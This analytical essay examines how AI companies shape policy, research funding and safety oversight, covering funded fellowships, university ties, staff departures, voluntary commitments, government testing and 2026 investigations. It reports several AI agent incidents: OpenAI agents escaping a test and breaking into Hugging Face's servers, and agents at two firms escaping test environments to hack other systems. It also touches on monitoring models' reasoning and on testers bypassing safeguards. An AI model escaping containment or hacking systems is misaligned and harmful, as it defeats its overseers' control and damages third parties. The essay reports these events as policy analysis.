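In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Few congressional offices can afford technical staff, so they welcome experts who cost them nothing. Critics feared that the fellows would steer legislators towards focusing on catastrophic risks and adopting licensing rules that could help OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Transformer, two academics, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, accused people worried about catastrophe of distracting officials from present harms such as biased algorithms.

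Horizon replied that it took no positions on policy and let fellows form their own views. Outside groups have also paid for congressional fellows for decades. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific society, which is a more direct conflict of interest.

Transformer's writer, who describes himself as worried about catastrophe, argued that AI companies' lobbying mattered far more than his own side's. He said Meta alone had thirty lobbyists working on AI. His argument is weaker now, because groups that favour AI regulation had outspent their opponents on elections by mid-2026.

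Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic are a conflict of interest, and the public should know about them. But Congress passed no licensing law, and Politico didn't identify any other rule that a fellow had skewed in Anthropic's favour. The fellows may have led some legislators to think about catastrophe first, which would be agenda-setting, but those legislators were also hearing about it from executives and in the news. The programme doesn't fit the recruitment version well, because it sent people with technical knowledge into government instead of the firms.

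### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that technology companies' grants to universities can have similar effects to the tobacco industry's research funding. Tobacco companies' lawyers often chose which projects to fund and favoured work that blamed lung cancer on causes other than smoking, such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for financial ties between 14 technology companies and computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could trace the funding of 33 professors who had written about the ethics of AI. Nineteen of them, or 58%, had received grants or awards from the companies. If past jobs and funding for graduate study are also counted, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

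That broader count would include someone who did a brief internship decades ago. The 58% is also almost exactly the rate among all the AI professors in the study, so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence academics, because no lawsuit has released documents like those that exposed the tobacco companies. They argue instead that professors who need grants will adapt their research questions to suit their funders.

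*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes another way that money can change a field without anyone being dishonest. A company gives grants and data to researchers whose opinions already suit it. Those researchers publish more, win promotion and become editors, and the field gradually adopts their approach. Companies can also keep unfavourable results secret or cut off data that outside researchers need.

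Even the choice of a statistical test can favour a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient test when they measured how its platform benefits people's well-being. In a later study with academics, votes for Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform, but the researchers applied a stricter test and did not count the fall as significant. A stricter test is good practice in a study that measures many outcomes, but using it mainly to test whether a product does harm favours the company.

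The best measurement of academic ties to technology companies concerns social media research, as do most of these examples. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. For 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the articles disclosed a tie. After adding estimates of editors' and reviewers' ties, the researchers concluded that at most one article in five was independent of the industry.

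A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years. Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms themselves work. That pattern suits the companies, but the study can't show that their money caused it, because Meta may find it easier to collaborate with people who study users.

AI companies have similar ties to universities. Birhane and colleagues list company-sponsored doctorates, company sponsorship of the main conferences on AI's harms, and professors who also hold well-paid company posts. However, Abdalla and Abdalla published their comparison with tobacco at one of those conferences, and Birhane and colleagues published their attack on the industry at another. Company money hasn't stopped severe critics from publishing there, but it may still affect what less determined researchers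 choose to study.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI attracted its first staff and donors with a promise and a warning. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. That December Musk, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to a new non-profit that would develop AI safely and share its work, but it received far less in donations. Some early researchers turned down much higher offers from larger companies.

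OpenAI's leaders knew that its ideals helped with hiring. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Because he was writing about openness, the email doesn't show that warnings about danger were a recruiting tactic. But in 2025, Fortune reported, twelve former employees told a federal court that OpenAI had betrayed the mission that first attracted them.

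Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed in a fraud, led the second, which raised $580 million. Both men were known for worrying about AI. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars since 2023, and they had ordinary commercial reasons to do so. Fear of AI therefore helped Anthropic get started before it had anything to sell, but it can't explain most of the money the company raised later.

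Anthropic has also been good at hiring. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. Anthropic's reputation for safety and its rising share value may both be reasons.

Some of the researchers who joined these companies because they worried about the dangers of AI also made the companies' products much better. In 2017 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. They hoped it would make AI safer, and it did make language models better at following instructions and less offensive. OpenAI then used the method to turn a program that only continued text into ChatGPT. This is the best evidence for the recruitment version, because research meant to make AI safer also helped start the commercial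 race.

### Dissent and departures

Many safety researchers have since left OpenAI, and some have criticised it publicly. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team that was supposed to get a fifth of the computing power, resigned in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, said later that year that about half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

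Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and complained of limits on what he could publish. According to Fortune (2024), he hoped his warnings would be more effective coming from a non-profit, because people often dismissed them as hype "when they come from industry".

Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. It dropped the practice after an outcry. But Jacob Hilton, a former employee, warned that staff might still fear being fired or sued, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported. That June, he and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, reprinted by VentureBeat, asking for a right to warn the public. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous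 hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

These people's next moves are mixed evidence. Kokotajlo and Brundage went to non-profits, but dissatisfaction with one AI company's safety record also helped staff or finance two others. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within a few months without a product.

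### The dismissals of October 2026

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident, disclosed that July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

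OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

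The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

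Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models monitorable, which partly means making sure people can read a model's reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that senior managers supported the work. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its corporate interests. The three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor.

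Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that has just had a serious security incident needs to control confidential information, and it may have evidence it can't publish. But OpenAI's public statements are too vague to check, while the researchers' explanations are specific enough for the company to rebut. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for what it called a leak. He said the company told him he was fired, rather than just warned, because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security.

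The dismissals could make other researchers more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know which conversations with METR broke the rules will probably talk to METR less. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to embed independent auditors in the company. OpenAI could do both without reopening the three cases.

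### Influence and dependence

Safety researchers inside the firms have some influence. Korbak, for instance, could help METR investigate an incident that outsiders could not have examined alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement asking the American government to support ways of slowing AI development if necessary, was signed by 394 OpenAI employees, by the researchers' count. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed it, although his chief scientist had signed.

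The two companies gave up little by endorsing the statement, because it called for tools to slow everyone down later and didn't require either company to slow down now. Staff have been much less successful when they have asked for something expensive, such as a fifth of the computing power.

Employees also have a financial interest in their company's success. OpenAI's board had the formal power to restrain the company, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many were loyal to him or distrusted the board, which had barely explained its decision. They were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares worth far less.

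A company has less reason to resist its technical safety staff than its policy staff. Customers want models that follow instructions, so research on control can improve both safety and sales. Policy staff may conclude that the law should stop their employer from releasing a product, and no company is likely to pay for that advice for long. Legislators should therefore trust a company's engineers on how a model behaves more than they trust its policy team on what the law should require.

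AI companies have hired many of the people who fear AI most, and some of those people have helped speed up its development. Universities, non-profits and government institutes still employ many capable independent researchers, but these researchers mainly lack access to records of how AI systems behave in use. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders structured access to these records, with some protection from lawsuits for companies that provide them. A researcher with a legal right to the records would not need a company's permission, or a job there, to find out what its products do.

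## Who writes and checks the safety rules for the most capable models?

Outside researchers usually need a company's permission to study the newest AI models, and for several years governments did too. In the authority version of the argument, warnings of catastrophe make officials depend even more on the developers, much as officials left biologists in charge of their own safety rules after the Asilomar conference.

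Authority over a powerful model includes deciding what counts as dangerous, testing for it and stopping a release. From 2023 to 2025, developers did nearly all of this. In 2026, governments began to take some of that authority, though not always in response to warnings.

### The 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having employees and outsiders test new models before release, protecting the models from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. President Biden's officials negotiated the text with the companies. The testing promise applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and the companies chose the tests.

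No official had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. The average company earned little more than half the available points, and 11 earned none for protecting their models from theft. Companies have good reasons to keep their security measures private, so some may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to find out.

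A company that broke such a promise risked little beyond embarrassment. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of violating a similar commitment made at a summit in Seoul. Google denied this and faced no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, can treat a broken public promise as deception, but it must show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

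Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that drafts good practice for testing advanced models and helps its members share information about threats. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund and govern the forum, and it has no public penalty for a member that ignores its advice. Its influence comes mostly from acting early, since its members had already written several safety plans by the time legislators wanted to know what one should contain.

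### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these plans, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The plans rely on "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic based its safety levels on the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

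AI developers write their own safety plans. They set the risk thresholds, arrange the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The plans still have some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

But a company can also change a limit that has become inconvenient. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and promised regular reports on risk instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

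Kaplan has a point, since a careful company that stops may lose the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and won praise for it. Officials can't rely on a commitment that a company may withdraw when keeping it hurts its business. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but still lets them rewrite those frameworks if they explain why.

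### Government testers

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after the warnings of 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar promises in the spring of 2026. Its writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

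The testers are capable. By the end of 2025, Britain's institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But companies take part in the tests voluntarily, and neither institute can forbid a release.

The public also learns little from the tests. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) relays a Time magazine report that the British institute often doesn't disclose its results or whether the company acted on them. The institute cites security and intellectual property as its reasons. Nobody should publish instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, but the institute could say whether it found a serious problem and whether the company fixed it. Without that information, a company can advertise that the government tested its model even if the results were poor.

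### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials much more power because a statute supports it. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code with comments from nearly a thousand participants. The developers also met separately with the drafters, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. After the code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

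A company can decline to sign the EU's code of practice, but it must still comply with the AI Act. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while Meta, which didn't sign, has to show it in some other way. Under the code, a developer writes its own safety framework, decides how much risk to accept and does much of the testing. But it must send the framework to the European Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators.

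Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. A fine of that size would matter even to Google, unlike California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

### The White House Accord

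On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president the week before.

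Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft of the accord and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign.

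The accord's signatories agreed to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to give staff enough authority to keep the models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to review by an independent committee of each company's board. The accord set no penalties or dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they may keep quiet about failures they share.

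The dates for the pledges came in December, after the companies met a task force of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

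An auditor hired by a company has a reason to please it. Yew and Judge, writing before the accord, compared company-backed testing of AI to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the banks' own bonds, so an agency that gave poor ratings could lose business. AI auditors could face the same pressure unless the government chose them or published standards for their work.

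Trump's explanation for leaving the companies in charge was close to what the authority version predicts. He said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because "they're very complex", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the accord's main author was Zuckerberg, who had opposed the July statement on slowing AI development and had long played down talk of a takeover. Amodei, the most prominent executive warning of catastrophe, signed a text he had not written and called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

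The accord fits the exemption version at least as well. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of such legislation. The companies offered to police themselves and got no new legal duties in return, although the accord leaves room for later laws.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who drafted it | Who checks compliance | What follows a breach |
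|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Biden's officials and the companies | No official body | Bad publicity, or possibly an FTC case for deception |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Its member companies | The members | No public penalty |
| Company safety frameworks, from 2023 | Each developer | Mainly the developer | Bad publicity; state fines where a law applies |
| US and UK testing agreements | The institutes and the developers | The institutes, as far as companies give access | The institutes can't block a release |
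| EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | The Commission's AI Office | Fines or limits on sale for breaking the AI Act |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Auditors whom the companies hire, and board committees | No penalty |

### Safety techniques as tools of legal influence

Yew and Judge argue that a company can use safety techniques to influence the law. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that programmers could use software to reduce the burden of the law on them. The makers of file-sharing networks, for example, tried to design them so that copyright law would not quite apply. Wu called this avoidance and contrasted it with efforts to change the law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge think AI companies can use technical work both to avoid the law and to change it.

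The best example of AI companies changing the law is how they describe tests of models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that this testing was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about California's SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet in the companies' own safety frameworks, Anthropic says its tests provide "strong evidence" of a model's abilities, and OpenAI calls its tests "science-backed". The companies present testing as reliable enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support a law.

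Yew and Judge say these claims reinforce each other. Because the science is young, companies and governments pay for more research, some of it through grants from a fund that the Frontier Model Forum's members support. The research makes the voluntary commitments look more rigorous, which weakens the case for a law. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land ahead of a larger fire to stop it from spreading. They also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance to customers that its policy "will not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products".

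The two claims about testing are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. A test may be good enough to warn a developer that a model could be dangerous and still be too unreliable to justify a fine. But a company that takes this position must also accept that a reassuring result from an immature test is weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

Yew and Judge don't claim that safety techniques fail to protect people. Their evidence is mainly what companies have written, which can't show that any legislature held back as a result. California and the EU later required safety frameworks, so the voluntary ones did not prevent regulation there. They did influence its content, because legislators required companies to publish and follow a kind of document the companies had already devised.

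### The expertise that regulators lack

Defenders of these arrangements reply that regulators need knowledge that only the developers have. A developer knows what data it used and what went wrong in training, and it can run a model without its safeguards. Its engineers may have worked on the model for a year before an official sees it. A regulator who knows much less could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. A detailed standard could also be out of date by the time it takes effect.

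This is a good reason to involve developers in testing, but it doesn't follow that they should decide what to release. A regulator can depend on a company for information without giving up its authority. Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs and know far more about them than the Food and Drug Administration does, but the agency can demand the results and refuse approval.

Regulators can still fail badly when they depend on the companies they oversee. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and it did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The regulator had the legal power to stop the aircraft but lacked the independent knowledge to use it in time. AI regulators need both the power and the knowledge, so giving the British institute a veto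 would help only if it also kept its expert staff and its access to models.

Governments also know things that developers don't. Much of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon is secret, so Anthropic has worked with American nuclear officials to test for that ability. Officials can also learn by using the models. In the spring of 2026 the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer.

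### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some of the American government's pressure on Anthropic in 2026 came from a contract dispute and had little to do with catastrophe warnings. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which meant it could lose business with the government and military contractors.

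Federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The administration kept defending the designation in court while some of its officials worked to get Mythos into more government agencies. Doing both would have been odd if the government had sincerely thought the company's software was a threat to its supply chain.

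Anthropic and the government disagreed about who could set limits on military uses of AI. Anthropic claimed authority over its customer, partly on safety grounds, and the government rejected the claim. The designation was a punishment for refusing a contract, not a measure to control a dangerous model, so it doesn't count as a result of Anthropic's warnings.

### The turn towards review before release

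The clearest case of a company losing some control because of a warning began with Mythos. In 2025 the Trump administration had ended Biden's testing requirements and removed "safety" from the American institute's name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". JD Vance had suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

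Officials changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to it. Within weeks they were discussing a formal government review of new models, Platformer reported, citing the New York Times. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. It cited security and a concern that Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve the government, which Anthropic denied.

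In early June Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Companies can decline to take part. The order gave the government a better chance of finding a danger in time, but no new power to stop a release.

Officials could try Mythos themselves, so it is hard to tell how much they were responding to Anthropic's warning and how much to the model. Without the announcement, they might have learned about the model's abilities later. They questioned Anthropic's decision about who should have access, whereas the authority version predicts that frightened officials will defer to the developer.

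Greater government control has its own dangers. Some critics of pre-release review feared that the administration would hold back models it considered "woke", or use the threat of delay to get favours from companies. The dispute with the Pentagon gave them reason to worry.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. It took both models offline for all customers but kept its older ones available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

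*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the government acted because officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the concern seemed to be a narrow method of getting Fable to help with certain cybersecurity tasks, and that the government had not given it detailed written support for this. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

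The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then the government had kept a leading company's best products off the market for 18 days, which is a strong counterexample to the idea that warnings leave the developers in charge.

The immediate cause of the government's action seems to have been a specific security finding, but Anthropic's own warnings probably contributed. Calling a model too dangerous for the public gives officials more reason to act when someone finds a way around its safeguards. Politics may also have influenced how harshly officials responded, since they were already fighting Anthropic in court. Their quick reversal is some evidence against the theory that they wanted to punish the company, but the government published too little for outsiders to judge.

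Anthropic was right to complain about the process. An official who can shut down a product on a Friday afternoon without detailed reasons could also do so to punish a critic. The remedy is to require evidence and allow a quick appeal. Anthropic's leaked draft bill went much further that October and would have made even a justified order hard to obtain.

### Investigations after the 2026 incidents

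Later in the year, governments responded mainly to things that had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had pressed for faster testing months earlier and that staff had raised concerns about security. Basu describes the White House Accord, signed the day that report appeared, as the US government's response to a series of safety failures. Customers and campaigners can also respond through the courts. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the break-in.

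In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation it began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena gives officials a legal right to see what a company would rather keep private, which no voluntary testing agreement does. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force changes to the design of its models.

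In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, opposed a settlement with a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews, warning that punishing the makers of general-purpose tools could discourage innovation. But his agency now holds that companies can be liable for what their AI agents do (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines, so he could end up investigating the same companies whose voluntary promises he encourages.

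The FTC chair doubts the companies' sincerity and questioned why they wanted more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, because competitors who agree to limit what they make often raise prices. But a company that sincerely feared a race would ask for the same thing, since it might be willing to slow down only if its rivals did too. Officials could protect the public by approving and supervising specific safety limits, without letting the companies coordinate on anything else.

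By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale but might have little power over an unreleased one, even if it had hacked other systems.

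The incidents prompted these inquiries, but the Commission's powers come from the AI Act. People who warned of catastrophe had supported the Act's binding duties for the most capable models. Because of the Act, the Commission already had a procedure and a scale of fines when the agents escaped, while officials in Washington were using export controls and consumer law, which Congress had not written with AI models in mind.
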